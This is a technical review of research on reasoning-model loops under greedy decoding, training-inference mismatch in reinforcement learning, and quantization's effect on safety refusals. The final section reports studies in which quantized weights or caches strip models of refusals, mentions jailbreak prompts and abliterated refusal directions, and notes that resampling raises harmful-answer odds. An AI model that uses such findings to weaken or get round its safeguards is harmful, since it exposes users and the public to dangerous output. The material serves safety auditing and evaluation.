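The OpenThinker3 models are students, trained to imitate text that QwQ-32B generated. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop about as rarely as the teacher. The difference between 30% and 4% therefore means that errors in what the student learned contribute to looping, along with greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues demonstrated two ways such errors can cause loops.

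**Risk aversion.** Suppose there are n equally common types of situation, each with its own correct next step. The teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. A student that can't tell the situations apart has to use the same probabilities in all of them. It maximizes likelihood by matching each step's overall frequency, which is p for the easy step and (1 − p)/n for each of the n correct steps.

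With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each hard step gets 0.7/5 = 0.14. The teacher's greedy choice is the correct step, at 0.7, but the student's is the easy step, at 0.3. If the easy step leads back to the same situation, the greedy student repeats it forever. The same thing happens for any n of 3 or more. Sampling lets the student escape:

| Temperature | Easy step | Correct step | Average tries before leaving the loop |
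|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | Never leaves |

The five hard steps remain equally likely at every temperature above zero, so only one escape in five is in the right direction.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in small transformers trained to solve mazes. In each maze, five paths leave a junction and one leads to the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the right path is hard to learn, but going back is easy. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.48% of the mazes and sampling in about 20%, no better than picking one of the five paths at random. In mazes with shorter paths, the transformers learned to choose correctly and didn't loop.

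**Correlated errors.** Loops can also appear when nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the maze, each training example followed one of the five paths at random and started again after each dead end. The transformer learned probabilities within about 0.05 of the correct 0.2, but the same path tended to stay slightly ahead. The top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Greedy decoding turns this slight preference into a fixed rule, as it did with the log-odds of 0.1. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 44% of the mazes, compared with about 99% for sampling.

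The transformer can't only have been copying its own earlier choices, because the second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never took it.

Even a perfect student could loop in this maze, because its five probabilities would be equal and any fixed rule for breaking ties would pick the same path each time. As in the example with the cost limit, memory can replace randomness. Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples so that the probability of each path already tried fell by 0.1 and the probabilities of the untried ones rose. Greedy decoding then reached the goal every time and never repeated a path.

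Loops can also strengthen themselves. Pipis and colleagues made one in every thousand training examples a pure loop between the start and the junction. These examples were too rare to noticeably change the transformer's early choices, but once the transformer had begun to loop, its probability of going back rose towards 1. Real training text contains some repetitive passages, which could have a similar effect.

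### What a higher temperature does and doesn't fix

Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it breaks loops without correcting the probabilities that cause them. How well it works depends on how large the errors in those probabilities are. In the maze with correlated errors, where the probabilities were nearly right, responses at temperature 1 averaged 29.6 tokens, close to the teacher's 29.9.

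The errors were larger in the maze with a hard choice. Pipis and colleagues also trained a transformer in this maze on examples that sometimes included a wrong path, so that it could learn to explore. At temperature 1 it reached the goal 72% of the time, but its responses averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The OpenThinker3 models also wrote longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures, even though they rarely looped.

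One AIME problem makes the difference between student and teacher easier to see. The smallest OpenThinker3 model got stuck repeating that each two-letter word is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut its response just before the final loop and had both models continue from there. Under greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model and asked GPT-5 which ones contained a useful insight:

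| Temperature | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| 1 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

The student did better at a higher temperature, but still far worse than the teacher. These results come from a single problem, chosen because the student had looped on it, so they don't measure how common the pattern is. The maze experiments show that both mechanisms can cause loops, but not how much each contributes in real models.

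A lasting fix would have to change the training. Pipis and colleagues suggest finding the points in the teacher's text that the student predicts badly and adding short hints there. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily help. A version of Phi-4-reasoning given some additional reinforcement learning looped in 45% of its responses at temperature 0, compared with 43% for the original.

### The settings that developers recommend

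Developers of open-weight reasoning models generally advise users to sample. Arthur (2026) reports in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* that the recommended temperatures usually range from 0.6 to 1. The recommended temperature was 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and 1 for GPT-OSS-20B, all released in 2025.

Whether a model uses greedy decoding or sampling can affect what researchers conclude about it. Arthur gave people and models 160 short puzzles about which of two explanations better fits a story, and tested whether the models wrote more reasoning on the puzzles that took people longer. After adjusting for puzzle length, the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B was 0.41 with greedy decoding and 0.55 with sampling at the recommended temperature. For Qwen3-32B, it was 0.23 and 0.32. The correlation for DeepSeek-R1 was also higher with sampling,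 but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Temperature may not explain all of the increase, because Arthur also averaged 25 sampled runs for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B and 10 for DeepSeek-R1, and averaging removes random variation that weakens a correlation. The results took 8 to 19 runs to stabilize. Testing a model at its recommended temperature can therefore take many times as much computation as a single greedy run, but the greedy run uses a setting that the developer advises against.

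## What happens when the generating software and the training software disagree?

Reinforcement learning for language models usually runs the same model in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM writes the answers, known as rollouts, and a training engine computes the gradients. Developers split the work because writing is slow and inference engines do it much faster. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QaRL*, put the writing at roughly 70% of training time. The inference engine receives fresh weights after an update, but even with identical weights the two engines give the same token slightly different probabilities. The difference for one token is the log-ratio

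δ = log p(token) − log q(token)

where p is the training engine's probability and q is the inference engine's. If p is 0.505 and q is 0.5, δ is about 0.01.

These training methods use the score-function estimator, which requires on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the same probabilities used to compute the gradient. Here the generating software samples answers from q, but the training software computes the gradient from p, so the data are off-policy even though both use the same weights. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch.

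Small differences add up over a long answer. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' δs. If the δs are independent with a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. A shift of that size multiplies or divides the answer's probability by about 2.7.

Errors add up faster when they share a direction, and this is unavoidable to some extent because the generating software is more likely to pick tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the training software does. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured a log-probability error of about 0.02 per token with an 8-bit inference engine. On long answers the total was 8.9, which is a factor of more than 7,000 in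 probability, although no answer had more than 377 tokens.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of a sum can change its value. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit floating-point format: (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it to 2. The 16-bit formats that most engines use have much finer steps but the same problem. The engines may also use different kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip. Even the same kernel can add numbers in a different order when its input has a different shape, and the shapes differ because an inference engine produces one token at a time while a training engine processes a whole answer at once.

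This is also why the same prompt can give different outputs at temperature 0. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order of the sums, which changes the logits slightly and can change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), identifies varying server load as the main cause and rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

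Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) found such a near-tie when they ran Qwen3-8B on two engines (*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*). In an answer to a mathematics problem generated with greedy decoding, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", but the training engine ranked a colon and a line break first.

The differences are larger in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny change can send a token to different experts. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-probabilities from two engines at 6,000 positions in a mixture-of-experts model and in a dense one, which has no experts to choose between. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.336 in the mixture-of-experts model and 0.079 in the dense one, and differences above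 0.5 made up 9.87% and 0.003% of the total, respectively.

On average, the two engines chose different experts in 3.69 of the model's 24 layers. The standard deviation rose from 0.240 where all the choices agreed to 0.457 where they differed in at least seven layers. Even 0.240 is three times the dense model's figure, so different choices at the current token can't be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues suggest that different choices earlier in the text may also contribute.

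### Does the mismatch make training collapse?

Training runs can fail for many reasons, so to isolate the effect of the mismatch, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. They then trained the same models with VeXact and with vLLM, using a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch of answers. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved at first but began to get worse after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on a mathematics contest fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the contest score reached 0.534.

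The same pattern appeared with GRPO, a common algorithm that takes several updates from each batch and limits how far they can move a token's probability from its old value. With VeXact, the reward of a 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, it fell to about 0.4 when the old value came from the inference engine, and eventually to almost zero when the training engine recomputed that value. Two other random seeds gave the same result.

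An update should make tokens from good answers more probable and tokens from bad answers less probable. In the first 10 steps of another run, the probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens moved in the wrong direction with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run, because the engine was the only thing that changed. It doesn't follow that every mismatch does so:

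- Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models without any correction, and all three finished slightly better than they started, though worse than with the best corrections.
- Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit inference engine for 800 steps without correction, and it remained stable.
- Li, Zhou and Lan trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit engine for only 40 steps. It reached 26.4% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles, compared with 46.5% when the engines used the same precision.

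None of these studies disputes that mismatch can cause collapse. They differ on how soon it does, and Marek and Ryabinin offer an explanation.

### A bias that feeds itself

Suppose a model chooses between tokens A and B, and either choice earns a reward of 1. The training engine gives A a probability of 0.50, and the inference engine gives it 0.51. The gradient for A's logit is 0.5 when the inference engine samples A and −0.5 when it samples B, so the average gradient is 0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01. If the two engines gave A the same probability, the average would be 0. Training therefore raises the probability of A, even though A is no better than B.

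If the inference engine's probabilities were fixed, this would stop at 0.51. But the inference engine receives the new weights and makes the same error again, so by the time the training engine reaches 0.51, the inference engine is at about 0.52. The probability of A keeps rising. Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift and separate it from the useful part of the update:

average update = (average reward × average score) + covariance of reward and score

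The score is the gradient of log p for the token the engine drew, and the term in parentheses is the drift. Subtracting the average reward for each question, as GRPO does, reduces the drift but doesn't remove it, because partway through an answer that is going well, the expected reward is above that average.

If drift builds up over time, a larger mismatch should cause an earlier collapse. Marek and Ryabinin tested this by adding fixed random errors of three sizes to the inference engine's weights. One existing method collapsed at about step 160 with the smallest errors, step 80 with the middle size and step 20 with the largest. A mild mismatch could therefore look harmless in a short run and still cause trouble in a long one. They didn't test that directly, but used severe mismatches on short answers as a stand-in for long runs.

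### Reweighting the tokens

Importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution by p/q, which corrects for the engine drawing some tokens too often and others too rarely. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.50/0.51 and B gets 0.50/0.49, and the average gradient returns to 0. But the weights can be very large for rare tokens. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.001, the weight is 10, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Truncated importance sampling caps the weight, often at 2. Masked importance sampling drops any token whose weight falls outside a set range. Both make the updates less noisy but leave some of the drift uncorrected.

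Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed cap treats tokens unequally. If ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds for a token, its weight is

p/q = p + (1 − p) × exp(ε)

With ε = 0.5, the weight is 1.58 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.06 for one with p = 0.9. The size of ε hardly depends on p, so they cap exp(ε) instead of the weight. The resulting cap on the weight is 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p), which is 3.07 at p = 0.1 and 1.23 at p = 0.9. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

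| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.93% | 35.21% | 67.84% |
| None | 30.99% | 35.83% | 68.26% |
| 16-bit format with finer steps (FP16) | 31.02% | 36.07% | 68.53% |
| Truncated weights | 31.40% | 36.02% | 69.14% |
| Masked weights | 34.18% | 36.73% | 68.99% |
| Cap on exp(ε) | 34.78% | 37.16% | 69.88% |

Capping exp(ε) gave the highest average each time, but its lead over masking was often about as large as the variation between training runs.

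Zhong and colleagues came closest to VeXact's results by both truncating the token weights and discarding whole answers with a large total mismatch. They point out that without an exact engine for comparison, developers must choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

### Subtracting the drift

Score centering, the method that Marek and Ryabinin propose, subtracts the average score under the inference engine's probabilities:

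centred score = score − Σᵥ qᵥ ∇ log pᵥ

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v. In the example it equals 0.01, exactly the drift. No weight can become very large, because the method doesn't divide by q. Storing every qᵥ would take about 20 terabytes for a large batch, so Marek and Ryabinin store qᵥ only for the 128 most probable tokens and approximate the rest. This adds less than 1% to training time.

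One test on the 30-billion-parameter model reduced the inference engine's cache (its stored results for earlier tokens) to 4 bits. Uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% training accuracy and truncated importance weights reached 51%. With a harsher form of rounding, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance weights 12%, and every other method less than 5%. Score centering uses no importance weights, so its success supports the view that drift causes the collapse.

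It works less well when the inference engine has old weights. Many systems let the engine keep writing while training continues, so some answers come from an earlier version of the model. Li, Zhou and Lan split each token's log-ratio into a numerical part, which remains at the same weights, and a lag, which comes from the weight updates since the engine last received a copy. With an 8-bit engine, the numerical part stayed near 0.02 throughout training. With an engine that kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, the lag grew about a hundredfold. The table shows the final accuracy of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which started at 8.2%:

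| Correction | 8-bit engine | Engine with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

According to Li, Zhou and Lan, the numerical part of the mismatch adds a nearly constant bias, and score centering removes most of it. The bias from the lag compounds, because a biased update moves the model further from the engine's copy, which makes the next update more biased. Reweighting slows this down only while the reweighting factors stay fairly even, so they send the engine a new copy whenever the factors become too uneven. With this rule and a combination of clipping and centering, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for training without a mismatch.

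### Making the engines agree

Other fixes reduce the mismatch itself. Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which can make output at temperature 0 repeatable. VeXact combines these kernels with a shared implementation of the model to match the training engine exactly. According to Gu and colleagues, bit-for-bit agreement makes computation take about twice as long on average.

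Routing replay records which experts the inference engine used and makes the training engine use the same ones. This removes routing differences but leaves ordinary rounding differences.

Switching from BF16, the usual 16-bit format, to FP16 gives finer steps but a smaller range. Marek and Ryabinin, citing earlier work, say the switch greatly reduces the mismatch, but in tests by Yu and colleagues it barely improved accuracy. The smaller range can also cause failures. When Gu and colleagues kept the main copy of the weights in FP16, some gradients became too small to represent and training broke down.

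The main reason to accept a mismatch is speed. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 8-bit weights and activations made text generation 10–20% faster for an 8-billion-parameter dense model and 30–50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They trained the larger model with an 8-bit inference engine, a 16-bit training engine and truncated importance weights. The mismatch grew, then spiked around step 700, and accuracy dropped sharply. When both engines used 8 bits, training stayed close to the all-16-bit run. The same mixed setup had worked in another of their experiments, with a different training engine and smaller batches, so a successful test in one system doesn't guarantee stability in another.

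Gu and colleagues applied the same idea to 4-bit weights, using quantization-aware training so that the forward pass in training used the same low-precision arithmetic as the inference engine. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 51.2% on mathematics tests, compared with 45.7% when only the inference engine used 4-bit weights and 52.1% with 16 bits throughout. Matching the engines reduced the speedup over 16-bit training only slightly, from 1.4 times to 1.3 times.

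Part of that gain may come from a change to the training objective. Gu and colleagues noticed that 4-bit engines sometimes produced runs of repeated or garbled tokens in long answers, and limited how much those answers influenced the updates. They also kept importance weights to correct the remaining mismatch between their two engines, which still use different kernels.

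## Do refusals and other safety behaviours survive quantization?

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, and developers usually check the result at full precision. Researchers who repeat these checks on quantized copies report either the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests the model declines) or the attack success rate (the share that produce a harmful answer). Their findings conflict. Some quantized models stop declining most harmful requests, many hardly change, and a few decline more than the original.

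### Refusals that fall while quality holds

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a quantized model that still writes well also needs a safety test. It covered 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, including GGUF versions at several precisions and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions. It measured quality partly with BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference answer.

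Kadadekar classed a version as a hidden danger if its quality fell by at most 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine versions fitted this definition, and a tenth missed the quality limit by 0.12 points:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
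| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3 bits | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2 bits | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | GGUF, 2 bits | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions but only three of the 34 quantized GGUF versions, and those three are all nominally 2-bit or 3-bit.

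According to Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which covers the same experiments, the smallest Llama model's apparent quality gains came from degenerate, repetitive output. Anyone who read those answers would probably have noticed the damage. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B are better evidence of a hidden failure, because the refusal rates of their AWQ and GPTQ versions fell by 12 to 23 points while BERTScore stayed within 1.5 points of the baseline.

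The size of the drop also depends on how the answers are labelled. When a language model judged them, the largest change among the GPTQ versions was 51 points instead of 68, and no 3-bit GGUF version changed by more than 8.2 points. By that measure, the change in the 3-bit Llama-3.2-1B would fall below the 10-point limit. A second, stronger judge relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. Kadadekar reports that the relabelling changed none of the ten classifications.

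Kadadekar then looked for an internal sign of the damage in 17 full-precision, AWQ and GPTQ versions. Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations. In every quantized version, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, where 1 means identical. It was as well preserved in the dangerous versions as in the others. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two directions, so it doesn't show how far a harmful request moves the activations along them.

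Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true in both safe and dangerous versions. Changes in the model's confidence and in the entropy of its first token didn't distinguish safe versions from dangerous ones either.

The wording of the refusals was more informative. In the versions that lost the most refusals, the remaining refusals were longer and opened in more varied ways. Kadadekar combined four measures of these changes into a score. A cutoff of 0.10 flagged all ten versions in the table and cleared 23 of the other 35. The share of unique openings alone caught nine of the ten. Kadadekar fitted the score to these same versions and warns that other models and formats would need a new calibration. Computing the score also requires the model's replies to harmful requests, so it takes little less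 work than scoring those replies directly.

### Audits that find little change

Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, which tested nine models from six families. They compared the 16-bit originals with 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ versions at six temperatures, and a panel of six models judged about 322,000 responses. In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit version's attack success rate was no higher than the original's. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

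Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found that the best method depends on the model. They put 1,067 difficult prompts to two models and had a language model judge the answers. AWQ and QUIK round each weight separately, while QuIP# and AQLM replace groups of weights with entries from a list. The table shows the share of safe answers:

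| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. The number of bits predicted safety poorly: AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QuIP# at 4 bits on Llama and QUIK at 4 bits on Mistral.

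Other results are inconclusive. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), AWQ raised the share of safe answers from 92.9% to 93.7% for Gemma-7B and lowered it from 83.3% to 80.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both changes are smaller than the standard deviations of the measurements, which were about 1.5 points for Gemma and 3 points for Llama.

### Rounding the cache instead of the weights

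Servers can also save memory by quantizing the key-value (KV) cache, where the inference engine stores earlier results. The weights stay at full precision, so checking only the model file won't reveal the change. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Using greedy decoding and a safety classifier as the judge, they measured the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance once the cache was quantized.

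With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 3%. The point of collapse varied widely between models:

- Qwen-2.5-7B began to collapse at 6 bits and lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits.
- Llama-3.1 lost 1.7% at 3 bits and 58.1% at 2 bits.
- Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

Not all these failures were hidden. Qwen's perplexity was about 1,800 times its normal value at 6 bits, which any quality test would catch.

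Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to channels, the individual numbers that make up each stored vector. When all the channels share one scale, a channel with a wide range increases the spacing between levels for the others, just as an unusually large weight does for the other weights in its group. Almost all the values in a channel with a narrow range can then round to the same number.

A shared scale can destroy a model's refusals if they depend on narrow channels, even while most of the cache remains accurate. In Mistral-7B's most sensitive layer, giving each channel its own scale prevented 76.9% of the refusal losses. Separate scales help less when refusals depend on wide channels or on many layers at once.

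How many refusals a model loses depends on the number format as well as the number of bits. Qwen-2.5-7B lost only 0.2% of its refusals with evenly spaced 8-bit levels in simulation, but 30.3% with an 8-bit floating-point format in the vLLM engine. It lost 7.1% with another 8-bit floating-point format, which uses one more bit for precision and one fewer for range.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree even about the same model. In Kadadekar's tests, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell 23 points when it was quantized with AWQ and 21 points with GPTQ. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested the model with jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past safety training. The AWQ version complied about as often as the original, and the GPTQ version 5.2 points less often. The two studies used different prompts, quantization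 software and definitions of failure, each of which can change the result.

The measured effect of quantization on safety depends on what counts as a failure. A garbled reply isn't a refusal, but it doesn't help the user do harm either. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 10, while its quantized version refuses 40, answers 10 and produces gibberish for 50. The refusal rate falls from 90% to 40%, but the attack success rate stays at 10%.

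In the study by Kharinaev and colleagues, human annotators labelled 90.6% of the original Llama's answers safe, and 78.8% of the 2-bit QuIP# version's. Unsafe answers accounted for about half of the drop, and errors such as gibberish for most of the rest. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports a more extreme case, in which a Gemma-7B model quantized with SmoothQuant gave no safe answers and no unsafe ones because 99.8% of its output was invalid.

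Multiple-choice tests can miss even a deliberate removal of safety training. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a Llama model from which other researchers had removed the refusal direction. Annotators labelled only 58.7% of its answers safe, but it scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice safety test, the same as the original model.

Kaya compared each original model with its 8-bit version, which predicts text almost equally well. Between 3.0% and 10.1% of prompts received a different label, but the changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Counting only refusals that turned into compliance, as Xu and colleagues did, would make such changes look like damage. If a model refuses 800 of 1,000 requests, and its quantized version answers 40 of those but refuses 40 others that the original answered, this method would show a 5% loss of refusals even though the refusal rate is the same. Such changes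 can't explain Qwen's loss of 90.3%, but they make losses of a few percent hard to interpret.

The number of prompts determines how small a real shift an audit can detect. If a share c of the labels changes across n prompts, the standard error of the shift in the overall rate is about √(c/n). With c = 18%, which is typical of Kaya's 4-bit results, the standard error is 4.2 points for 100 prompts and 1.3 points for 1,000. A 5-point shift could therefore easily be chance with 100 prompts, but would be strong evidence of a real change with 1,000.

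**Prompts near a tie.** Most of the changes occur where the original model was already undecided. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) models this for reward models, which score answers. If m is the difference between the original's scores for two answers and σ is the typical size of the rounding noise in that difference, then

probability of a changed decision = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 31% when m is half of σ and 2.3% when m is twice σ. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the changed decisions had an m of less than 2σ. The formula works less well for chat models acting as judges. For one 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted changes in 23.6% of decisions, and the actual figure was 37.6%.

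The same reasoning would explain why models with strong safety training often still refuse after quantization. If a model is far more likely to refuse blunt harmful requests than to comply, a test made up of those requests will show little change. Jailbreak prompts bring the probabilities of refusing and complying closer together.

Kaya's main experiment tested whether a model reacts to any disturbance of its weights or only to the exact errors that rounding makes. For example, if a weight of 0.23 rounds to 0.20, the error is −0.03. Kaya built a version of the model with every error reversed, so this weight became 0.26. In other versions, Kaya shuffled the same errors among nearby weights or replaced them with random noise of the same size.

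Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B by supplying the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and checking whether the model continued it, and Llama-3.2-3B with 400 jailbreak prompts. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant answers, in percentage points:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4 bits, rounded to nearest | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image of the 4-bit errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
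| Average of six shuffled or random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M (GGUF, about 5 bits) | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Ordinary 4-bit rounding made Qwen more compliant and Llama less compliant. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests written like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift on either test.

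The random versions averaged close to zero and the mirror versions tended to shift in the opposite direction, so the direction of each shift depends on the specific errors. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where the three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, about half the real shift. Neither mirror result was statistically significant on its own, but each differed clearly from the real 4-bit result.

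Each combination of model, quantization method and calibration data produces different rounding errors, which may be why audits of the same model at the same number of bits have different results. Quality measures don't show which errors are harmful. When Kaya applied only half of each rounding error to Llama, the model's predictions of ordinary text hardly changed, but it complied 5.8 points less often.

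Kaya also measured how far the activations moved along the refusal direction. The 4-bit Qwen's activations moved away from refusal, as its behaviour would suggest, but so did those of several versions whose behaviour hadn't changed. Kadadekar likewise found no reliable internal sign.

The two studies also had similar results with Q4_K_M, a widely used GGUF format. It did not significantly shift either of Kaya's two models, and it changed the refusal rate of each of Kadadekar's six by no more than 2.7 points, according to the judge. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after the full set of safety tests.

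**Model size.** Quantization often weakens safety behaviours more in smaller models. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B fell by about three times as many points as that of Llama-3.2-3B. In *MOMAT* (2026), quantization raised the attack success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model by 4.4 and 3.0 points on two sets of prompts, and lowered that of a 13-billion-parameter model by 0.7 and 2.0. But even the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals when Xu and colleagues reduced its cache to 2 bits.

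Judges can agree on the direction of a shift but disagree about its size. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya's automatic judge found a rise in harmful replies of 6.2 points, while labels by Kaya, the only human annotator, gave 19.4 (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Many replies reached the 128-token limit just as the model began to comply, and the judge tended not to count those as harmful. Keyword matching can be worse. In Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 137*, keyword labels agreed with a model's labels with a kappa of only 0.147, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

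### Temperature changes more answers than rounding

Prasad and Pal found that temperature made decisions more unstable than quantization did. At a temperature of 1, decisions were unstable on up to 53.0% of prompts in the most vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate had changed only modestly. The combined effect of quantization and temperature was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects, with an index of compounding that ranged from −0.195 to +0.045.

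An average can hide this instability. A model that answers a harmful request 5% of the time has an attack success rate of 5% on that request, but a user who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four unquantized models, using four temperatures and five random seeds. For between 18% and 28% of the prompts, the models refused in some runs and complied in others.

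A higher temperature doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made fine-tuned Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral-based ones. *Q-resafe* (2025) includes an example in which lowering Llama-2-7B's temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 produced an unsafe answer.

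Most of the quantization audits above used greedy decoding, so their results don't directly measure how often a model fails at the temperatures developers recommend.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Refusal tests also miss harms that appear in longer writing. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, asked models to continue articles that open with a stereotype, and counted how often they challenged it, corrected it or declined to continue. At full precision, Qwen3.6-27B did so in 85.6% of its answers and Gemma-4-31B in 63.4%. The study also included Bonsai-27B, a model trained from Qwen3.6-27B to work with 1-bit weights. Two language models judged the answers:

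| Version | Bits per weight | Change in rebuttals | Change in endorsements, first judge | Change in endorsements, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Gemma | 4.0 to 8.5 | −1.1 to +4.4 | −1.5 to +1.5 | −2.1 to +2.7 |
| Qwen | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 | −7.5 |
| Gemma | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 | +5.0 |
| Bonsai | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 | +17.4 |

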